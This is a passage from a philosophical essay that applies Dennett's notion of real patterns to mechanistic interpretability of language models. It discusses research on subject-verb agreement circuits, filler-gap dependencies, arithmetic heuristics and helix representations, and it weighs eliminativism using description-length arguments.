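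"Bar code, with these exceptions" can describe frames from either program. Dennett doesn't claim that nobody could tell them apart. The first program nearly always puts the edges of the bars at exactly 10, 20 and 30, while the voting program often shifts them by a dot. But someone with good evidence about which program printed a frame can still reasonably ignore the difference and use the simpler description.

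Dennett thinks that much of the order in behaviour arises this way. Natural selection and learning preserve some regularities because they are good design. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, and a brain may similarly come to follow a rule of thought without storing a statement of it. Dennett and Paul Churchland add that language may make brain states look more definite than they are, because the states vary along many dimensions but people have to express them in separate words.

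A realist could object that the voting program does contain a counterpart to the bars, since the programmer chose the five positions. Only the edges lack one. The example is therefore better evidence that some features of a pattern can lack an inner counterpart than that a whole pattern can. It also shows only that a pattern can arise this way. It is hard to find out which kind of process is at work in a brain, but researchers can look inside a network and change what they find.

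### The exchange about grammar

Futrell and Mahowald agree with Dennett about grammar, holding that linguistic structure is real whether or not anyone finds a mechanism for it, because the mechanisms may be irreducibly complex. But they don't want linguists to "declare victory" after finding a compressible pattern in behaviour, and they suggest that finding the mechanisms may be the grand challenge of cognitive science.

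They imagine an ideal result for c-command, a relation between positions in the tree that linguists draw for a sentence. One neuron in a language model would be positive if the first of two words c-commands the second and negative if it doesn't. They add that no real experiment would be so clean. Failing to find such a neuron would be hard to interpret, because the researchers might have used the wrong method, or the model might not use c-command, and perhaps people don't use it either.

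In the commentary *Keeping it real*, Millière (2026) agrees that grammar is a real pattern but thinks researchers can establish more than this. Many stable statistical regularities are real patterns. A grammar is traditionally a hypothesis about an algorithm, which specifies both which sentences are acceptable and how to build and transform structures step by step. An algorithm is more abstract than a circuit, since networks with different parts can carry out the same algorithm.

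Millière proposes to test such hypotheses with causal abstraction, which requires interventions on a description to match interventions on the network. For subject-verb agreement, the description would have variables for the number of the subject (singular or plural), the number of any attractor and the form of the verb. An attractor is a noun between the subject and the verb that may lead to the wrong verb form, like *cabinet* in *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*. Researchers would then do interchange interventions on the activations thought to hold the subject's number. Sutter and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that a sufficiently elaborate map can match any algorithm to any network, so Millière would allow only fairly simple maps and require the match to hold for new inputs and interventions.

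In the commentary *The language of real patterns*, Nefdt and Ladyman (2026) ask where the pattern is. Formal linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition look for it in the minds of speakers, while computational linguists look for it in what people say and write. Nefdt and Ladyman also suspect that the comparison with the Game of Life is backwards. If language were like Life, formal grammar would be the simple underlying law and usage would emerge from it.

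A language model's bottom level is its weights, and a list of over a hundred million weights is nothing like the simple rule of Conway's Game of Life. A clean grammatical algorithm could still exist at a level between the weights and the verbs the model produces, and Millière wants to look for one there.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that a pattern can be real and explanatory without mapping neatly onto any single mechanism. If linguistic competence required a circuit that implements a rule exactly and without loss, brains would lack it too. They share Millière's enthusiasm for causal experiments but are less confident that the results will single out one algorithm.

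### Two claims about agreement

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because "GPT-2 makes the verb agree with the subject" can mean two things. The behavioural claim is that the agreement rule and its exceptions are a short description of the verbs GPT-2 prefers, including in untested sentences. The algorithm claim is that GPT-2 follows the steps in the rule, finding the subject, determining whether it is singular or plural, and using that to choose the verb.

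Neither claim implies the other. A network could prefer the right verbs without following the rule's steps, as in the logic puzzle, where two different calculations always gave the same answers. It could also follow the rule's steps and still often prefer the wrong verb, because something else affects its choice.

| | Behavioural claim | Algorithm claim |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Preferred verbs in ordinary sentences | Preferred verbs after interventions inside the network |
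| Evidence for it | The rule and its exceptions are shorter than a list of the verbs, and the rule holds for new words and kinds of sentence | Swapping the activations for a step changes the verb as predicted, with a simple map and on new sentences |
| What would undermine it | A simpler rule that ignores the subject does as well | The swaps fail, or different steps predict their results as well |

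Fodor's demand for an inner counterpart is reasonable for the algorithm claim, which is about the inside of the network, but the behavioural claim doesn't need one. Futrell and Mahowald defend the behavioural claim when they call grammar real without a mechanism, while Millière wants to test the algorithm claim. Nefdt and Ladyman's question also concerns the text the model learned from, where agreement is a pattern in what people wrote. That text is a third set of data and needs its own bit count.

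Models in other sciences can also represent real regularities without representing their causes, as Ladyman and Nefdt argue in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* Newton's theory of gravity, for instance, contains no mechanism by which gravity crosses space. Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, was as accurate as that of Copernicus. Ladyman and Nefdt conclude that language models can be good models of some aspects of human language even if they don't reveal its mechanisms.

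### What verb choices can establish

GPT-2 made no errors after plural subjects and erred after 21% of singular ones, which is enough for a rough bit count. If half the subjects are singular, the exceptions take about 0.37 bits per sentence, while a plain list takes one bit. A 50-bit rule plus its exceptions is then shorter than the list after about 80 sentences. This assumes that the receiver can already identify the subject of a sentence. If explaining how to do that took another 10,000 bits, the rule and exceptions would still be shorter after about 16,000 sentences.

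The subject is often also the noun nearest the verb, so "agree with the nearest noun" is a serious alternative to "agree with the subject". Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues (2025) that separates the two rules. The researchers trained networks on English-like text in which the subject always stood right next to its verb, so both rules fitted every training sentence. When the rules required different verb forms, the networks preferred *The key to the cabinets is*, as people do. This is strong evidence that the rule about subjects holds for new kinds of sentence.

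A network might also have memorised which verbs follow which nouns. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) describes a test for this with 2,800 sentence pairs, in which up to three attractors separate the subject from the verb. The researchers then replace the subject with an invented noun, *wug* or *wugs*, so the network can't rely on having seen it before.

Errors generally become more frequent as the number of attractors rises, in both people and language models, so they are not scattered evenly the way the noise in the bar-code frames is. This uneven distribution is consistent with a clean inner rule that the attractors interfere with, but also with there being no clean rule at all.

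We can better understand GPT-2's errors by comparing the probability of *is* after a singular subject with its probability after a plural one, rather than comparing *is* with *are* in one sentence. *Is* was more probable after the singular subject every time, and *are* was more probable after the plural subject in 95% of cases. So the number of the subject nearly always moved the probabilities in the right direction, even though *are* was more probable than *is* in 21% of the sentences with singular subjects. In those sentences, something else, perhaps a general bias towards *are*, must have outweighed the effect of the subject. These results fit a clean signal with interference, but they also fit a signal that varied in strength from sentence to sentence.

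Futrell and Mahowald cite the contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins proposed for vision, as a reason to infer similar mechanisms from similar behaviour. According to the principle, if a problem is hard because a solution must satisfy many constraints, there are probably few solutions, so different systems that solve it should converge. Resnik objects that sharks and dolphins hunt similar prey by different means, since sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Even if the principle holds, it only makes convergence likely, so researchers still have to examine the network's internal mechanism.

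### What interventions have found

Networks that behave almost identically can rely on different internal mechanisms. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes four two-layer transformers that learned agreement from template sentences, starting from different random weights. All four were between 99.2% and 99.4% accurate on sentences with zero to three attractors. The researchers then blocked the connection through which the second layer reads the subject when the network predicts the verb. In three of the networks, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance level. The fourth network's accuracy did not collapse in this way, but it did collapse when they blocked the connection in both layers at once.

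Their verb choices would never have revealed this difference, but the four networks may still share an algorithm. All of them seem to fetch the subject's number and use it to choose the verb, though they differ in which layers can do the fetching. In Millière's terms, that would be one algorithm with two implementations.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies subject-verb agreement in a larger model, Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights. It traces agreement to only 18 of the model's roughly 131,000 neurons and one attention head, a component that moves information from one word's position to another's. The head carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb, and neurons in later layers promote or suppress particular verb forms.

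The researchers also tested whether they could safely leave out the attention heads that act within the subject's position. Replacing these heads' contributions with average values reduced the model's preference for the right verb only from 3.48 to 3.43 on their scale.

Naming the 19 parts takes only about 310 bits, so this part of the mechanism isn't irreducibly complex. But the circuit only carries the grammatical number to where the model uses it. It doesn't explain how the model determines that a noun is singular or that it is the subject.

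The broadest causal evidence comes from Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They studied agreement and two other constructions in fifteen languages and four models of 1 to 3.4 billion weights. For agreement they used sentences like *The man near the cabinet is*. At each layer and at several word positions, they looked for a single direction in the activations such that swapping the values along it between the singular and plural versions of a sentence would change which verb the model preferred. They tested each direction on 100 new sentence pairs and measured how far the swap moved the odds from one verb towards the other.

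Directions found in one language also worked in others, significantly better than in the controls. One control kept the sentences but replaced the verbs with unrelated words such as *dog* and *run*. Transfer was stronger between languages with more similar grammars, which would be surprising if the directions had only matched words with their translations. The swaps worked at the subject in early layers, at the words after it in middle layers, and at the last word before the verb in late layers. This is what we would expect if the models store the subject's number and pass it to the verb.

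The study provides good evidence for one part of the algorithm claim, that a variable for number affects the verb. It provides less evidence about the model's mistakes, because the researchers trained the swaps only on sentences the model already handled correctly. Their score also isn't an IIA, so we can't use it to calculate how many bits the description saves.

These sentences also don't test whether "subject" is the right word, because the subject is always the first noun and the rule "agree with the first noun" predicts the same results. A sentence such as *Near the cabinets, the man is waiting* would distinguish the two rules. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) guards against rules based on word position by including deliberately ungrammatical prompts such as "There key near the boxes", but the subject is the first noun in that example too.

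Boguraev and colleagues accept that their method doesn't reveal the complete mechanism. For example, a direction learned from English might transfer badly to Arabic because Arabic has a dual form, used for two things, as well as a singular and a plural. The experiment would show the poor transfer but not that the dual form caused it.

*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) studies another kind of grammatical link and suggests where an inner variable can differ from a linguist's rule. In *I know who the man liked*, the word *who* fills the role of the missing object of *liked*. Linguists call this a filler–gap dependency and find it in many constructions. The study reduces it to a causal model with one yes-or-no variable for whether the sentence contains a filler.

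Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, searched for such a variable in seven constructions, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights. They learned a direction from some constructions and tested it on others, such as *It was the boy that the man liked*. In sentences with a single clause between filler and gap, transfer was significantly better than in both controls, one of which was agreement, at every word position. But the shared mechanism didn't seem to extend across clause boundaries. A dependency to which linguists give a single description may therefore correspond to more than one state in the model.

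These experiments show that parts of the grammatical description have counterparts inside the network, but not whether those counterparts are as clean as Fodor would require. Futrell and Mahowald report a 2021 study by Papadimitriou and colleagues, which found that language models represent subjects robustly but in degrees. The models represented the subjects of passive and intransitive verbs as less subject-like than those of active verbs with an object, so sorting words into "subject" and "not subject" loses information.

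On this evidence, the inside of the model resembles Dennett's blurred bands more than his bar-code rule. The choice between *is* and *are* would then make a blurred distinction sharp, as words do in Dennett and Churchland's account of belief. But as with the probe on P, the model may not use what researchers can read from its activations. Researchers could test this by setting the activations to values partway between "subject" and "not subject". If the preferred verb changed abruptly at some threshold, the model would be treating subjecthood as nearly all-or-nothing. If the odds of each verb shifted gradually, the sharp category would exist only in the description.

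## Should noisy descriptions give way to lower-level ones?

If "subject" is a sharp category only in our description of a network, we might do better to describe the blurred states inside the network. The philosopher Paul Churchland took a similar view in 1981. He argued that talk of beliefs and desires is a theory of why people act as they do, that the theory is probably wrong, and that neuroscience will one day replace it. Eliminativists, who hold this view, want to drop a noisy high-level description once a lower-level one predicts better.

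Churchland agreed that everyday psychology works well, and Dennett quotes him calling it "a marvelous intellectual achievement" that still gives more insight into people's behaviour than any other theory. But Churchland complained that it explains little about things such as sleep and mental illness and has hardly changed since ancient Greece. On Dennett's reading, Churchland expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that everyone will switch to it, except perhaps in daily life.

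Dennett grants that a lower level will always predict some of what a higher level treats as noise. The lowest level, which he calls the neurophysiological "bit map", lists the complete state of the brain and leaves no errors. But a bit map doesn't compress anything, and using it takes an enormous amount of calculation. Anyone can predict that a person will duck if we throw a brick at them. To predict it from the brain, we would have to trace the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles.

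So a rival description must be compact as well as more accurate to justify switching. If it is barely shorter than the bit map, Dennett expects people to ignore the call to give up beliefs, as they ignore philosophers who urge them to give up tables and chairs. He doesn't rule out a better rival, but he thinks Churchland is relying on a hunch that one will be found.

Scientists have made such replacements. Physicists once explained heat as a fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones. They dropped the fluid when the motion of molecules accounted for the same facts and for others, such as the heat that friction produces. The new theory was short because it gave general laws about molecules, not the position of each one.

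### Predicting people from physics

Suppose calculation took no time or effort. In earlier writing, Dennett imagined Martians who, like the aliens outside the coffee shop, predict people from physics alone and have no concept of belief. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares by telephone and correctly predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But the broker could have used another telephone or other words, and the market would have reacted the same way. Martians who don't notice this have missed a pattern, even though they predicted every event.

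An eliminativist can reply that the Martians needn't miss the pattern, because they could calculate that the share price would have been the same if the broker had spoken differently. But then they would have put a huge variety of physical movements into one class, orders for 500 shares. To say which other movements belong in that class, they would need something that plays the same role as our talk about what the broker wants, so they would have found the same pattern and described it in different terms.

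The Martian example shows that a perfect lower-level predictor doesn't make a higher-level pattern less real, because the shorter description still exists even if nobody uses it. It doesn't show that beliefs are indispensable to everyone, since the Martians can predict without them.

Researchers who have a network's weights are in much the same position as the Martians, since they can reproduce every answer exactly. But hardly anyone proposes calling the weights an explanation. People who doubt high-level descriptions of networks usually argue instead that networks have no short description at all, or that the true description is a long list of small rules.

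### Is there a short description to find?

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a reason for pessimism in a 2018 interview. A network can detect pedestrians in images, but if there were simple rules for doing this, Hinton said, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott extend the argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. They argue that if such a short explanation captured what the model does, we could probably make the model itself vastly smaller. Short explanations also leave out the edge cases, which no simple rule handles correctly and where the risks often lie.

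This is a strong argument against a description that is both short and complete, but Dennett's test requires much less. Suppose that half of a set of photographs show a pedestrian and that the network answers correctly for 95% of them. The rule "it answers yes when there is a pedestrian" then saves 0.71 bits per photograph compared with listing the answers one by one. If stating the rule takes 50 bits, the savings make up for that after about 70 photographs. The rule is short only because the receiver can already recognise pedestrians, just as "it adds" is short only for someone who can add. Hinton is right that no short message would teach a receiver to recognise pedestrians.

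The point about edge cases is harder to answer. A bit count weights all errors equally, so a description that fails on one input in a thousand looks nearly perfect, even if the network steers a car into someone on that input. Researchers can note the failures they know about and run the network itself in those cases, but they can't do this for failures they haven't found.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude the opposite of Churchland. They want researchers to put less effort into neuron-by-neuron accounts and to start from higher-level properties, as meteorologists study weather without tracing molecules. Some of their evidence comes from lower-level descriptions that didn't hold on new inputs. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding a group of neurons that seemed to carry out one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. When the format of the task changed slightly,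 those neurons accounted for less of the model's performance.

Futrell and Mahowald quote both Hinton and this essay as examples of a pessimism that linguistics can help to counter. Linguists already have compact theories that predict how people will judge sentences they have never heard. They argue that anyone who wants to understand how a language model handles language must use or reinvent the concepts of those theories. That is a good reply if the pessimist thinks complex behaviour can't have a short description, but it doesn't show that the processes behind the behaviour have one.

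### A bag of small rules

Other researchers have described those processes, and their description suggests that the tidy algorithm is an illusion. Arithmetic is a good test case because we know several tidy algorithms for it, such as adding column by column and carrying.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models with 6 to 70 billion weights. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced activations with those from a different problem to find the parts that mattered. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, the parts they kept accounted for 96% of the model's performance on their measure. About 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough in each of the later layers.

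Many of these neurons responded to simple numerical patterns. One was most active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to even answers, or to answers with a particular digit in a particular place. Together, such loose rules can pick out a single answer. "Between 150 and 180", "middle digit 5" and "last digit 8" each fit many numbers, but only 158 fits all three.

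A program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. To test whether the rules mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy, which had been about 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the rule covered and by less on other problems. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

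The small rules are noisy descriptions too. A neuron counted as following a rule if the problems it responded to most strongly overlapped by 60% with the problems the rule covers. So an eliminativist who replaces "it adds" with a list of these rules replaces one approximate description with thousands.

### Adding by turning circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave a tidier account of two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and of Llama 3.1. In their account, a model stores a number as a point on a generalised helix, with a position along a line and an angle on each of four circles. The circles complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add, the model combines the angles, much as the small network of Nanda and colleagues did. On the circle that turns every 10 numbers, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. These add up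 to 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, the position of 2, the last digit of 12.

They tested this by taking a sum that GPT-J had solved, changing the first number, and then restoring the original number's activations at a single layer. At the best layer, the real activations raised the score of the original answer by 8.34, activations calculated from the helix raised it by 7.21, and a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. They couldn't determine exactly how the neurons combine two helices into one. The fit was also weaker in Llama 3.1, which may use other methods as well.

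The two studies measured very different accuracies for addition:

| Model | Numbers up to 99, with a line of introduction (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | Numbers up to 300, sum only (Nikankin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 80.5% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 77.2% | 30% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 98.0% (version 3.1) | 97% (version 3) |

The error rate of "it adds" therefore depends heavily on the model, the numbers and the wording of the prompt.

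The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) treats them as opposing views, one based on algorithms and the other on heuristics. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 is active once in every ten numbers, so it could be part of the circle of ten. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found this kind of arrangement in Llama 3.1. They identified 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, which fall into separate groups that each compute the sum for circles of one size.

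### Do the small rules replace "it adds"?

We can compare description lengths for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. There are 90,601 sums of two numbers from 0 to 300, and a plain list of the answers takes about 9.2 bits for each, or 836,000 bits. "It adds" is wrong 3% of the time, and listing its exceptions takes about 43,000 bits. Even if the 3,200 small rules predicted every answer, including the mistakes, they would make a longer description than "it adds" with its exceptions unless each rule took fewer than about 13 bits. Stating the two ends of a range between 0 and 600 takes about 18 bits, and we would also have to say how strongly the neuron raises each score.

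The rules also don't predict the mistakes well so far. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. They expected fewer rules to apply to the wrong ones, but on average more did. The neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer on the problems the model got wrong, which is a weak basis for predicting any one mistake.

The description "it adds" captures a real pattern even in GPT-J's answers to the harder problems, where it correctly predicts only 23% of them. A blind guess would be right about once in 500 tries, so the description saves about 1.3 of the 9 bits needed to record each answer.

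The small rules describe a damaged network's answers better than "it adds" does. If we switch off the neurons that respond to even numbers, the rules predict which problems will show the largest drop in accuracy, while "it adds" gives no reason to expect a larger drop on one problem than on another.

Lower-level descriptions can also explain when "it adds" fails. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The model's scores for possible answers rise and fall every ten numbers, so a number 10 away from the right one also gets a high score. The scores also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which would explain why the model is more often too low than too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that the model was failing to carry, but the answers that were 10 too low did not come mainly from sums that need a carry, those whose last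 digits add up to 10 or more.

Adding the clause "and its errors are usually 10 too low or 10 too high" to the description is worth the few extra bits. Specifying a wrong answer among 198 possibilities takes 7.6 bits without the clause and about 3.5 on average with it. GPT-J made about 1,950 errors on the 10,000 sums, and more than half of the wrong answers were numbers, so the clause saves about 4,000 bits. The circles explain the errors, but "it adds" remains the main part of the description.

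The description "it adds" also carries over to new cases more easily than the lower-level accounts do. GPT-J seems to represent numbers above 99 differently from smaller ones, so the helix may need changes there. Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits, so Kantamneni and Tegmark expect the model to need extra steps to combine them. "It adds" needs no changes in either case, although its error rate may change. Dennett similarly wrote that the greater power of physical predictions comes with "a loss of portability".

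Some evidence suggests that one mechanism serves several kinds of problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as bare sums, word problems and Python code. They searched for the important neurons separately in each format and found a compact set common to all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. These corrections are limited evidence of a shared mechanism, because the copied activations may simply contain the answer.

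*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general addition circuit gives us reason to trust a model on sums it has never seen, as long as the circuit keeps controlling the answers. It also warns that the single label covers "an interacting plurality" of parts. That is a good reason not to infer a single mechanism from the description "it adds", but the description can still be accurate about the answers however many parts produce them.

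### When an eliminativist would be right

To work out "six months after August", Llama 3.1 seems to add 6 and 8, since August is the eighth month, and to convert 14 into February in later layers. Although the model stores the months in a circle, Feucht and colleagues found that it doesn't get the answer by going half-way round. When they copied the relevant activations from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month.

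This account also explains some of the model's mistakes. Within a single cycle, most mistakes occur when the answer passes the end of the year. For questions the model gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the copied activations produced the correct sum, 30, in 63% of tests. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

An eliminativist about the circle of months would therefore be right. "It adds, then converts" covers months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, so we don't need a separate circular calculation for each. It also predicts the results of swaps that the older description gets wrong. And it holds for new tasks, since directions found using only ordinary sums could steer the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. But the steering worked only when the signal was ten times its normal strength, so those directions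 may not be the whole mechanism.

The researchers found the replacement by looking at a lower level, but the replacement is also a high-level description. The heat fluid was likewise replaced by general laws, not by a list of molecules.

In general, an eliminativist is right to reject a description if a rival description takes fewer bits for the same data, counting its exceptions and any alignment map, makes fewer errors, and keeps both advantages on inputs that weren't used to find it. If the rival is more accurate but longer, the choice depends on the stakes, as it did for Jones and Brown.

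We can also drop a description before we have an alternative, if it does no better than a plain list on new inputs or fits an untrained network equally well. But the prospect of a better theory is not enough reason to drop one. Churchland's forecast about neuroscience may come true, but until it does, people who stop attributing beliefs will predict one another less accurately.
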